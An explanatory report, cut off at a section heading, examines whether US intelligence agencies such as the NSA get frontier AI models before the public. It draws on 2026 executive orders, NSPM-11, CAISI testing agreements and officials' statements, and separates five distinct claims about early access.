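# Do intelligence agencies get frontier AI models before the public? The evidence and what would settle the question

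## The five claims inside the question, and the background

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in the United States. A company's staff work with a new model for weeks or months before ordinary customers can use it. Intelligence agencies have clear reason to want the model during that period, because the newest models are good at finding security flaws in software and sorting through intercepted messages. Some of what passes between the agencies and the companies is public, but much of it is classified.

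Arguments about whether agencies get models first tend to go wrong because "early access" can mean several things, and the answer differs for each. Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), told a conference in Maryland in 2026, "We want access to all the models." According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that could mean using a service the company runs, installing a copy inside a government environment, or getting a model for security testing. An agency has had early access whether it spent two weeks measuring how well a model hacks or using the model to hack.

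The question contains five separate claims, in rough order of strength. The example after each one concerns an imaginary company, Larkfield, which will start selling its model L4 to the public on 9 May.

1. Government testers get unreleased models. In March, Larkfield lends L4 to scientists at the Commerce Department, who measure how well it writes malicious software.
2. Intelligence agencies take part in that testing. Two NSA specialists join the scientists and run a classified set of hacking problems on L4. When the test ends, so does their access.
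3. An intelligence agency has put to mission use a model the public could not get. On 20 April an NSA team sets L4 to work on finding a way into a foreign ministry's network.
4. Intelligence agencies routinely get models before anyone else outside the developer. The NSA has L4, then L5 and L6, then the models of Larkfield's rivals, each time ahead of the banks, the security firms and the civilian testers.
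5. They hold models or versions more capable than any the public has been told of. In a building with no line to the internet, the NSA runs a version of L4 that breaks into systems better than anything Larkfield has ever announced.

Claim 2 is about test access (using a model to measure its abilities and dangers), while claim 3 is about mission use (using it for the agency's own work).

Proving a higher-numbered claim does not necessarily prove the lower ones. An agency could buy a model for its own work without sitting in on a test, which would make claim 3 true and claim 2 false. A single secret version would be enough to prove claim 5, while claim 4 requires a routine practice. Claim 5 also depends on what the public knows about, which includes models it cannot use. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, published a long account of its abilities, and declined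 to sell it generally. An agency with that model would have had access to something the public knew about but could not use.

### The main bodies

The intelligence community is the set of US agencies that 50 U.S.C. 3003 defines as doing intelligence work. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. It belongs to both the intelligence community and the Defense Department, which causes confusion because a Pentagon contract may not cover it. OpenAI's Pentagon contract did not cover the NSA as of May 2026, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times story that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad and writes analysis for the president and senior officials.

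The government's main tester of AI models is a civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its parent agency, NIST, describes it in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* as industry's primary point of contact in government for such testing. CAISI is not an intelligence agency, so its access to a model supports claim 1 but, without further evidence, none of the other four.

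Two other bodies come up often. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office for cybersecurity, helps carry out Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show the government their strongest hacking models before other outsiders get them (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government. Microsoft has signed similar testing agreements with the institute and with CAISI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

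### From training to public release

During training, a developer's computers adjust the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make it what it is. The end of training does not yield a product. Staff still spend weeks teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, cutting the cost of running it and improving it at important tasks, as America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* explains. (The institute is a think tank close to the Trump administration.)

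Mythos Preview is a good example of these stages because Anthropic dated some of them in its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. The company saved snapshots of the model during training and also had a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. Early signs of the model's strength worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour review, its first of the kind, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff then got an early version on 24 February 2026. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model for hacking, loss of control, manipulation and help with weapons of mass destruction. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic gave it to a small number of partners for defensive security work in a programme called Project Glasswing.

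That was a limited release. For measuring lead times, public release means the date when any ordinary customer can first use a model. The public did not get its first model of this class, Claude Fable 5, until 9 June.

An agency could come in at any of these points:

- In training, a developer could show an agency a snapshot, or let it measure one.
- Once staff are using the model, an agency could share that use, months before a launch.
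- At the testing stage it could send its own people. Evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests, as NIST confirms.
- In a limited release it could be one of the chosen organisations.
- After public release it could buy what everyone else buys, or wait for a copy that runs on its classified network.

An agency would get the longest head start from access during training, and the next longest from access during internal use. Either kind of access would leave few traces. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that built it. They point out that such a system produces none of the signals that a product on sale does, such as user reports, press coverage and independent analysis. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 companies' undisclosed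 in-house models were about two months ahead of the public frontier. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the research group Apollo Research, warns that companies may release less to outsiders to keep a competitive edge, which could widen that lead.

The institute also writes that only company staff can use these undisclosed models, and argues that the government should have access too. This is only weak evidence that the government had no access in mid-2026. The institute was arguing for a change of policy, and a think tank would be unlikely to know of a classified arrangement.

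Lead time is the interval between an agency's first access to a model and the model's public release. If the NSA first gets L4 on 10 March and Larkfield puts it on sale on 9 May, the lead time is 60 days. If L5 goes on sale on 1 September and the NSA first gets it on 15 November, when a copy reaches its classified network, the lead time is minus 75 days. Lead time does not take other outsiders' access into account. If a bank got L4 on 1 March, nine days before the NSA, claim 4 would fail for that model, even though the NSA's lead time would still be 60 days.

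### Forms of access, and what each allows

The simplest arrangement is a hosted service, in which the agency sends requests over a network to machines run by the developer or its cloud supplier. The agency can use the newest version as soon as it exists, but the company sets the rules and can keep a record. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, customers of the current Mythos model must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which is awkward for anyone whose questions are themselves secret. The company can also withdraw the model or lose the right to provide it. Defense One (2026) reports that the NSA's red teams, who attack their own side's systems to find weak points, lost access to Mythos in June 2026 because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing.

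Running a copy of the model inside a government network lets an agency use it with classified material without sending anything over the public internet, but it delays access to new models. The intelligence agencies mostly run their classified models on isolated clouds that Amazon operates, and these need their own chips, power and cooling. The Philadelphia Inquirer, citing current and former officials, reported that in May 2026 a shortage of one Nvidia chip was keeping the CIA and the NSA from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on those networks, though the public could already use them. The agencies could have used their unclassified networks instead, but that would have risked exposing secrets.

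A model's safeguards are separate from where it runs. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are smaller programs that detect and block such requests. A version with reduced safeguards lets an agency see or use abilities that customers can't reach. CAISI often gets such versions for testing, because a refusal would hide the skill it wants to measure. Sometimes the testers examine the safeguards themselves. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and the UK institute non-public versions of their classifiers to attack.

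The strongest claim is that an agency possesses the model's weights. An agency that had them and was not bound by a contract could run as many copies as its hardware allowed, retrain the model on secret data, remove its refusals and keep it indefinitely, all without the developer finding out. The closest public case involves a nuclear weapons laboratory, not an intelligence agency. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), in a passage that van der Weij posted on the forum LessWrong, describes an OpenAI representative arriving at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of OpenAI's o3. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by August that year the model was running on its supercomputer on a classified network. The announcement includes no terms on copying or altering the weights,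 so it is unclear how free the laboratory is to do either.

### What makes access privileged

An agency's access is privileged if it comes earlier than the public's, is exclusive, or carries fewer restrictions. An agency often has one of these advantages without the others. The Los Alamos delivery shows that tight security doesn't imply early access. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. The briefcases arrived under armed guard about a month after that release, when any paying customer could already use the model.

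Anthropic built the Claude Gov family of models only for US national security customers. The models have looser limits and "refuse less" when they handle classified material. Anthropic also advertises better performance on intelligence documents and certain languages. This doesn't show that Claude Gov came out earlier than the public models of its day or is stronger in general. Because Anthropic announced Claude Gov publicly, its existence doesn't support claim 5 either.

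The third kind of privilege can matter more than it sounds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that the two are one model with the same weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a hacking task, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, so the public gets roughly Opus 4.8's skill on such tasks. Mythos 5 scores far higher at writing exploits, though the two forms perform about alike on most other work. The partners did not have the model early, since both forms came out together, but they could use it for hacking tasks in a way the public still could not. A claim about lead time therefore means little unless it specifies the version.

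The current generation has the same split. Mythos 5.2 is open to vetted security teams and life scientists, and Fable 5.2 is the public version. An agency using Mythos 5.2 would face fewer restrictions than the public, but so would every other vetted organisation.

### Why the answer matters

The case for giving the government early access is mostly about defence. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" and argued that defenders should use them first (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Vulnerabilities need to be found and fixed before attackers have the same tool, and the government runs many of the networks at risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says early review may reveal flaws and routes to abuse sooner. The America First Policy Institute adds that if a foreign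 intelligence service stole an undisclosed model, it would have better hacking tools than the American agencies defending against it, which might not know the model existed.

This is a good argument for test access and for defensive use. It supports claim 3 less, because the NSA's two jobs conflict. Protecting networks means repairing holes in widely used software, while getting into other people's networks means keeping quiet about them.

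Surveillance is the other worry. Agencies have long collected more than their analysts can read, and a model that picks out overlooked intercepts lets them use more of it. Officials answer that the law largely keeps the NSA and the CIA from gathering intelligence inside the United States. They told the Times in May 2026 that a classified contract with Anthropic, then close to completion, would bar use of its model on Americans' data. Kosiba has said that a human will always check the NSA's use of such tools against the law. These constraints are real, but compliance is checked by the agencies themselves or by courts and committees that mostly meet in private, and outsiders can hardly judge whether the rules suit a tool they do not know the agencies have.

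Secrecy also changes who makes the rules for the industry. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (6 December 2026) likened the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, complains that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics and into national security. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the June order lets the NSA's director, and no civilian regulator, decide which models count as dangerous enough for early review. The criteria are classified, so a developer may not know beforehand whether its model meets them, and the public has no chance to comment.

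Companies object on more commercial grounds. The government helps choose the trusted partners who get a strong model early, and Ropes & Gray expects that this could sort firms into tiers, with some getting preferential access to the most capable models. A bank with a month's early access can repair its systems while its competitors are still exposed. Developers also face pressure to join voluntary schemes, since staying out while rivals join may hurt their reputations. A Small Wars Journal article on the NSA's dealings with Anthropic says governments are securing preferential access before the law has adapted, and that Congress and allied governments may want to look more closely. The Congressional Research Service also raises a security risk, since government systems become more valuable targets as they hold more detail about unreleased models.

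## Presidential orders and statements by intelligence officials

In June 2026 President Trump signed two documents about who in government gets strong AI models, and when. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, gives developers a way to show the government a new model before other outsiders have it. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), of 5 June, Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the best models faster. Under the order, the NSA could be among the first outside a company to handle a dangerous new model, yet Trump wrote the memorandum as if national security staff were behind the public.

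### What section 3 of the order allows

Under section 3, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult several other offices, including NIST. CAISI has no role in the order, as Axios pointed out, although it is part of NIST and was already testing models under its own agreements.

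The benchmark, a set of tasks for scoring models, measures how well a model hacks. The agencies must also set a threshold, and the NSA's director decides whether a model passes it and so counts as a "covered frontier model". The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director, but does not need their agreement. The agencies share results with developers only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, complained that a company can decline to join the programme but cannot refuse the "covered frontier model" label, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

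Someone has to run the benchmark on the model, and early access could begin at this step. A developer may ask for a decision on a model still "under development", and the order sets no time limit on this step. The text in the Federal Register does not specify whether the NSA runs the tests, hands them to CAISI or accepts the company's scores. Because the tests are classified, a company could run them only with cleared staff on approved machines, so letting government testers use the model would probably be simpler. If those testers include NSA staff, claim 2 is true. That seems likely, since it would be odd for the NSA's director to rule on a model's hacking ability when no NSA specialist had looked at it. But this is an inference from the order's wording, and no record of an actual test supports it.

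A developer with a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners get the model before the public does, so the government's lead over the public is longer than its lead over the partners and could exceed 30 days.

Suppose Larkfield gives L4 to its trusted partners on 9 April and puts it on sale on 9 May. If the government gets a full 30-day window before the partners get access, that window opens on 10 March, 60 days before the public sale. If the order had existed when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April 2026, a full window would have opened on 8 March, 93 days before the public got a comparable model.

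Many news accounts leave out the partners. Breaking Defense described early access "for 30 days prior to publication", and Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a 30-day review "before public release". CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also omits the partners. A reader of any of these would think 30 days was the government's longest possible head start over the public. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) describes the 30-day period correctly.

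The 30-day figure is imprecise in other ways too. "Up to 30 days" can mean two days. If a developer skips the partner stage and sells to everyone at once, the window presumably ends at public release, though the order doesn't cover that case. Because the scheme is voluntary, a company could also show the NSA a model four months ahead without breaking any rule in section 3.

The order also promises "the Federal Government" access, without specifying which agencies. Developers can attach conditions on confidentiality and use, which could limit officials to testing. The public text neither authorises nor forbids mission use by an intelligence agency. The only use it provides for is defensive. CISA must help other agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The access provision could therefore support claim 3 only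 if a company's private terms allowed more than the order provides for.

The scheme's structure matters more for claim 4. The word "other" in "other trusted partners" implies that the government is a trusted partner, and it gets access before the rest. Something close to claim 4 would be true of covered models from August 2026 on if every developer followed the scheme for every strong model and the NSA always shared in the access. Both conditions are doubtful. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out or officials draw the criteria narrowly.

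Developers can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners. OpenAI did something similar on 26 June, before the framework was finished. It launched GPT-5.6 with very limited access and, for the first time, let the government vet authorised partners one by one, according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. Vetting gives officials influence over who else gets a model early, but they could do it without using the model themselves.

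Under its final clause, Section 3 cannot be read to authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, but the clause limits only what officials may do under that section. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls, a separate power, to make Anthropic cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the framework voluntary in name only. If developers agree, more of them will hand over models, which makes claim 1 more likely and claim 2 slightly more likely.

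### The 90-day draft

Trump was due to sign a longer version on 21 May 2026 but called off the event. The day before, Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) relayed a report that the planned order would let intelligence and other agencies review models before release. Gizmodo then published the full draft in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

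Section 3 of the draft matches the section Trump signed in June almost word for word, including the classified benchmark, the decision by the NSA's director and the bar on licensing. The only substantive difference is that the draft set 90 days and the signed order set 30. The draft also counted those days back from release to "other trusted partners", so on the Larkfield dates the government would have been 120 days ahead of the public.

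White House AI adviser David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the cut a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying releases. Companies often spend 30 days testing a finished model anyway, but a 90-day requirement might have delayed a launch. Sacks had reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating with the government, which suggests that some early access came before the order. Gizmodo does not say which agencies he meant.

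The cut did not reduce the intelligence agencies' role in the scheme, so it is not evidence of a decision to keep them at a distance. Trump said he worried that the order might interfere with America's lead over China.

### The framework finished in August 2026

The order's 60-day deadline was 1 August. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework had been finished on time and that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those three had given feedback on a draft. The official would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The benchmark is classified under the order, but the framework is a separate document. The official said it was withheld because the White House need not broadcast information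 "just because things are unclassified".

That is nearly all the White House has confirmed. The terms themselves come from people who attended or heard about a meeting with companies on 4 August. Three sources told Axios that the White House had no plan to publish the text, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. A second article that day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), gave the fullest account of the contents:

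- A covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. There was no clear definition of "state of the art" or of the risks.
- During the review, only a limited number of government employees may use the model, which has to sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from various parts of the administration take part in the review, so no single office controls it.
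- Officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible and to hold back early-stage ones.

The last point matters most for lead times. If companies follow this advice, a model will have little time left for a partner stage before its public release, so the government's lead over the public may be nearer 30 days than 60 or 90. Agencies are also unlikely to get snapshots from training through the framework, and would need some other arrangement to obtain them.

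The access rules suggest that the models are being used for testing, because detailed logs and a short list of users suit evaluators better than a large team of analysts or hackers working on foreign networks. The logs and user list could also one day establish who used an unreleased model and when.

The framework excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and Axios's sources said the text rules out any reading that would restrict such models after release. A company planning an open release can therefore skip the review, which limits how routine early access can be. The exclusion may not last, since Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. Even then, Chinese developers would probably stay out, because the framework depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill,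 and a source quoted in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that "China doesn't care about that."

These accounts need some caution. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the White House did not let people at the meeting scan or photograph the document, so the companies involved were essentially working from memory. Sources told Axios that companies still did not know at the time how to engage the government, who would review the models or what counted as covered. One source described the definition as "you know what I mean". An official said only that the White House was still working with industry on implementation.

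According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework. The list of trusted partners was still unknown, and Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a concern that firms that were not at the meeting might not opt in to a framework they could not read. A lawsuit now seeks the framework's text.

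### NSPM-11 and the gap between agencies and the public

NSPM-11 covers the Defense Department, the intelligence community and other agencies with a national security role, which it calls the national security enterprise. Section 2(a) directs them to work closely with companies so that the most advanced frontier models are "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Section 4(a) gives the defence secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of agencies with intelligence elements 120 days to update their buying rules. The new rules are meant to bring in the best models quickly from several suppliers, "closing the capability gap between what is available to the public" and what national security staff have.

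The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) clearly implies that the public is ahead of security agencies in access to AI models, though Trump does not say so outright. In the opening, he blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption. His remedy, in section 4(a), is faster onboarding, which would make no sense if staff already had better models than the public. Government Executive likewise described a growing view inside the White House that security agencies were too slow.

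This counts against claim 4 for the period before June 2026. If the NSA and the CIA had routinely received every strong model before all other outsiders, Trump would more naturally have written about keeping a lead. His addressees also include the CIA's director and the Director of National Intelligence, who would know whether the premise was false.

It is not strong evidence, though. The memorandum is a political document as well as an instruction. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) used it to attack the Biden administration for burdening AI adoption, and a gap made that administration look bad. More important, section 4(a) is about the workforce, while claim 4 could be true of a much smaller group.

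Intelligence agencies divide secret work into compartments, and only people cleared for a compartment may know what is in it. Suppose 40 people in one locked NSA office had L4 in March while everybody else at the agency used last year's model. Trump could order his officials to close the gap, and be right that there was one, even though those 40 people had L4 before the public. Early testing could also coexist with such a gap, because an evaluator who spends two weeks measuring a model's hacking skill doesn't give intelligence analysts a better model to use.

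The government can appear either ahead of or behind the public in getting GPT-5.6, depending on which evidence is considered. Officials were vetting the model's early customers in June 2026, before the public had it. But federal customers could not get it through OpenAI's government-approved enterprise service until August, after its public release in July, Defense One reported.

Section 3(d) calls for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" within 90 days, so the public text cannot be the whole policy. The annex might cover early access, mission use, weapons or something else. Such an annex is normal for a document of this kind, so its existence should barely change anyone's view of claims 3 to 5.

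Other parts of NSPM-11 bear on claim 5. Section 2(b) lets agencies customise AI technologies or develop their own where a commercial product will not do, which would permit a secret version of L4 that hacks better than the one on sale. Section 2(c), however, directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system they depend on or materially change it without their approval. An agency running its own copy of the weights on its own machines would have much less need for such an assurance, so agencies evidently relied on the companies for at least some of their important systems.

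Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, stressed that dependence in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which he wrote with Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. Nguyen wrote that the US government buys a great deal of AI that it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". His background makes this fair evidence against the idea that the NSA trains secret frontier models of its own. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a company quietly supplies a special version.

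NSPM-11 set a deadline of 3 September 2026 for the classified annex, a policy on AI in national security systems and a plan for secure computing facilities. Changes to buying rules and shared "data and model exchanges" between agencies were due by 3 October. The text does not require agencies to tell the public when they finish, so outsiders might not find out whether they met the October deadline on buying rules. Some of the other work, such as the updated Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, is more likely to become public.

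NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024. Under the Biden framework, frontier testing went through NIST, a civilian body, and Nguyen sees the new approach as bringing it in-house. But NSM-25 also required the NSA's AI Security Center to develop rapid classified testing of models' hacking abilities, so the government has intended something like claim 2 since 2024. Horowitz finds more continuity than change in the actual policy of the two memoranda.

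### How quickly new models reach the agencies

Officials' statements from before June 2026 mostly agree with Trump's description of the agencies as behind. In June 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told an Amazon conference that the agencies had made progress with AI but had "so much room for growth". She called the use of AI in top secret clouds a game changer, and said she wanted the government to buy technology where it could instead of building it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *DNI Transcript at AWS Summit* (2025) does not mention unreleased models.

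In a January 2026 memorandum from the Department of War (the Defense Department's other name), the secretary told officials to arrange deliveries so that staff could have the latest models "within 30 days of public release". The addressees include the heads of the NSA and other defence agencies. Meeting the target exactly would mean a lead time of minus 30 days, but the secretary clearly regarded that as an improvement, complaining that the department could not go on working with models "months or years old". By comparison, Microsoft had needed 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

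The most useful figure comes from Israel Soong, deputy director of the CIA's Office of AI, who said that in some cases the agency could give users new models seven to ten days after release. MeriTalk's *CIA Enters Scale Phase of AI Adoption* reported the remark, which dates from February 2026 or earlier. Soong was describing an existing practice and presented it as good news. CIA users therefore got those models after the public did, and "in some cases" implies that other models took longer.

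CIA director John Ratcliffe gave longer timelines than Soong on 30 June 2026, though for technology in general. Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, said that buying a new tool for the whole agency used to take as long as 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment, and that the CIA now aimed to complete most purchases within six months. His figures are compatible with Soong's because the CIA works with four large cloud suppliers, and adding a model to a service it already uses should be much quicker than buying from a new company.

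An agency can also have a model without using it every day. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency would put AI assistants into all its analysis platforms over the next few years. It had tested 300 AI projects in the past year, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

I would not expect any of these officials to mention a compartment with early access, even if one existed. They were speaking in public, some to suppliers, about tools for thousands of employees. Their statements are good evidence that those employees got new models after the public did, at least until early 2026, but weak evidence about anyone else.

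### Inventories of AI use

Memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, requires most federal agencies to inventory their AI uses every year and post a public version. The Defense Department and the intelligence community are exempt. The NSA is part of both and the CIA is part of the intelligence community, so neither has to publish an inventory.

M-25-21 also does not apply to AI inside national security systems, a legal category that includes networks for intelligence work and military command. A department such as Energy or the Treasury publishes an inventory but can therefore leave out the tools its own intelligence office uses. Mythos's absence from these inventories would not show whether an intelligence agency had used it.

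NSPM-11 may produce something similar, but out of public view. Section 3(c) calls for a policy on AI in national security systems that includes "reporting requirements" and is as consistent as possible with M-25-21, but it doesn't require agencies to publish the reports. Guidance issued with NSM-25 had already required agencies to keep a yearly inventory of high-impact AI uses, but Trump rescinded both the guidance and the memorandum. The government may still have old inventories, and any that list a model by name and date would be far better evidence than a speech.

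### Permission, intention and occurrence

Section 3 of the order allows developers and officials to arrange early access but doesn't require anyone to use it. NSPM-11 states an intention, which agencies may carry out late or only in part. Evidence that an agency got a model early would have to identify the model, the agency and a date of access before public release.

Even when an order allows early access and an agency wants it, the agency may not get to use the model before the public does. For example, Larkfield could offer L4 to the NSA in March, as the order allows, and the NSA could be keen to take it. If they then spent ten weeks arguing over who may see the logs, L4 would already be on sale before anyone at the NSA had used it.

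Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, described the agency's intentions on 27 August 2026. He said he wanted access to all the models, "and we're going to take advantage of that", and that many conversations were going on with frontier companies. According to Defense One, he did not identify the companies, say which models the NSA was using or disclose whether any developer had given it an unreleased system, which would have been actual early access. His silence is hard to interpret, because an official would probably keep quiet about such access whether or not the NSA had it. His wish for all the models suggests that the NSA did not yet have every model it wanted, but it could already have had some of them early. Defense One also noted that his comments did not establish that the pre-release programme was fully running.

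One on-record statement about the new process describes a submission that had already happened. In early September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted its Astra model for government review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That supports claim 1, although CBS doesn't date the submission or name any agency that examined the model. Altman also spoke of working closely with the safety institutes in the United States and Britain, which are testing bodies, but did not mention the NSA. Other developers may have submitted models too, but neither they nor the government have to disclose it.

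## Agreements that let government testers see unreleased models

Almost two years before Trump signed Executive Order 14409, developers agreed to give the US government access to unreleased models through the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. Since November 2024, the NSA has belonged to a testing group that CAISI chairs, so the agreements are relevant to claim 2 as well as claim 1.

### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

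OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to sign agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, each signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, so either company could presumably have withheld a model without penalty.

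CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It then had agreements with all four leading American developers and Microsoft.

The best public summary of the terms is in March 2026 slides from NIST (2026). CAISI gets "privileged access" to models before and after deployment and shares its results in confidence. The company also waives its terms of service so that CAISI's staff can try to jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards).

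One line in the slides, "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA", may refer to an agreement that CAISI had not announced. (GSA is the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies.) The wording is ambiguous, but if it means three labs, a third developer had signed by March, when only the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were public.

### What CAISI has tested

NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, "including on state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased". That establishes claim 1. CAISI had some reason to make its work sound impressive, but the companies would have known if the statement was false. Anthropic and OpenAI have also both described giving CAISI non-public material to test.

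CAISI also assesses models after release, and NIST did not say how many of the evaluations came before release, so the figure of 40 does not mean 40 unreleased models. An unreleased model can also be publicly known, as Claude Mythos Preview was that day, so the sentence does not support claim 5.

Testers have published very little about individual pre-release evaluations. In one of the few published cases, the American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024. Their own engineers and subject specialists had what the institutes called a limited period of access before release. They ran separate tests of the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and of how well its safeguards held up. Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on 22 October, and the institutes published an account four weeks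 later. The account included scores and comparisons with older models but not the dates when access began and ended, so readers can't use it to calculate how long before release the institutes had the model.

The timing of a more recent test is also unclear. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, "days before it was taken offline" in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The model had been public for only three days when it went offline, so the test could have come just before or just after its release.

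### How the NSA can join in

The AI Safety Institute brings in other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it set up on 20 November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA as a founding member under the Defense Department, alongside the Pentagon's AI office. The other founders were the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA) and the National Institutes of Health. NIST slides from March 2026 still list the NSA as a member, now with its own entry.

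By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. The March slides list only seven bodies, even counting CISA separately from Homeland Security, so some members may not have been named publicly. The CIA is on neither list.

Members contribute specialists and equipment, help design tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. They can also join CAISI's own evaluations. The agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, which the NSA would need if it used secret hacking problems.

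Membership could still involve little. Suppose CAISI is testing Larkfield's L4 in March. An NSA specialist might write a hacking problem for CAISI's scientists to run, run the problem themselves, or only read the results afterward. Claim 2 would be true if the specialist wrote or ran the problem, but reading the results isn't taking part in the test. Joint red-teaming suggests that members do more than read results, but NIST has not said whether the NSA has red-teamed a model before its release or only models already on sale.

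A former federal official gave a more direct account in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* (May 2026). The official said there had previously been "containerized optionality for the intelligence community and others to take a look at things", with companies doing "a lot of hand holding" and explaining what they expected the model to do. The official said the government now felt ready for a company to "just give us your tool".

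That sounds like a guided demonstration in a closed-off environment that intelligence agencies could choose to attend, which is weaker access than the word "testing" implies. The official was anonymous and was describing an option that the agencies may or may not have used. But the official mentioned it in passing while explaining how the new order would differ, and had no obvious reason to invent it.

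Claim 2 is very likely true. It would be strange if the government's best hackers had sat on the taskforce for a year and a half without joining any test of a model's hacking ability. But neither NIST nor CyberScoop's source named an unreleased model that the NSA had examined, so claim 2, unlike claim 1, rests on an inference.

### The dispute between Commerce and the spy agencies

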